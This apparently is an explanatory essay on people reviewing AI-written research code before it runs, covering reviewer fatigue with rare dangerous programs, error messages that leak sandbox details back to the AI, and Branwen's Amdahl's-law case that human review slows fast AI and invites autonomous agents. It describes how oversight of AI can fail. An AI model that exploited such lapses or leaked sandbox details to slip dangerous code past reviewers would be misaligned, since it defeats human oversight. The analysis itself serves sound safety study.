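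People who review research code could become worse at catching dangerous programs, because such programs are likely to be rare. Suppose one program in 1,000 is dangerous, and a careful reader catches 90% of those. Over 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. If the reader gets bored and catches only 20%, the chance rises to about 55%. People may not notice the decline, since almost every program the reader approves is harmless either way. Developers could measure it by mixing known dangerous programs into the queue and counting how many the reader catches.

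A person who runs the code may also pass feedback to the AI. If they paste every result into the next question, they give up the no-feedback restriction, even if they read all the code first. To keep some of that restriction, they would have to withhold part of the results, for instance by reporting that a method failed without including error messages that describe the sandbox.

Delay gives people time to notice a pattern across several attempts, but it doesn't help when a single program does all its damage in the first minute.

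Branwen weighs these benefits against the time lost waiting for people. He uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much faster a process can get when only some of its steps speed up. If people account for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. More generally, if people take up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. As the AI gets faster, people account for a larger share of the remaining time, and there is more to gain by removing them.

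He expects competition to turn this into steady pressure for agents, since customers generally want results rather than advice on how to get them. Yudkowsky similarly noted that plenty of software, such as a car's stability control, already acts without waiting for permission. But *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking of general AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent, and Drexler expected narrower tools to win out economically, according to Branwen's summary.

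How much review slows research depends on how long the experiments take. Suppose a person needs half an hour to read each program. If training takes six minutes, removing the review makes the loop six times as fast. If training takes two hours, the longest it took in Anthropic's April 2026 study, the loop becomes only 1.25 times as fast, at least during working hours. If training takes two days, the half hour adds about 1%, and even a 16-hour overnight wait for the reader would make the loop only about a third longer.

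Laboratories can also run experiments in parallel. A person who reads 16 programs in an eight-hour day could keep four two-hour experiments going at once, or 32 two-day ones. Amdahl's law limits the speed of a single chain of experiments, but a laboratory running several chains can read the code for one while a model trains in another.

Branwen's bottleneck is therefore most serious for quick experiments on small models, where a bad program usually does the least harm. A run that takes days is more likely to involve a large model, or an agent working for a long time with real tools. Having a person read the code first adds comparatively little delay to such a run, and a mistake could do much more harm.
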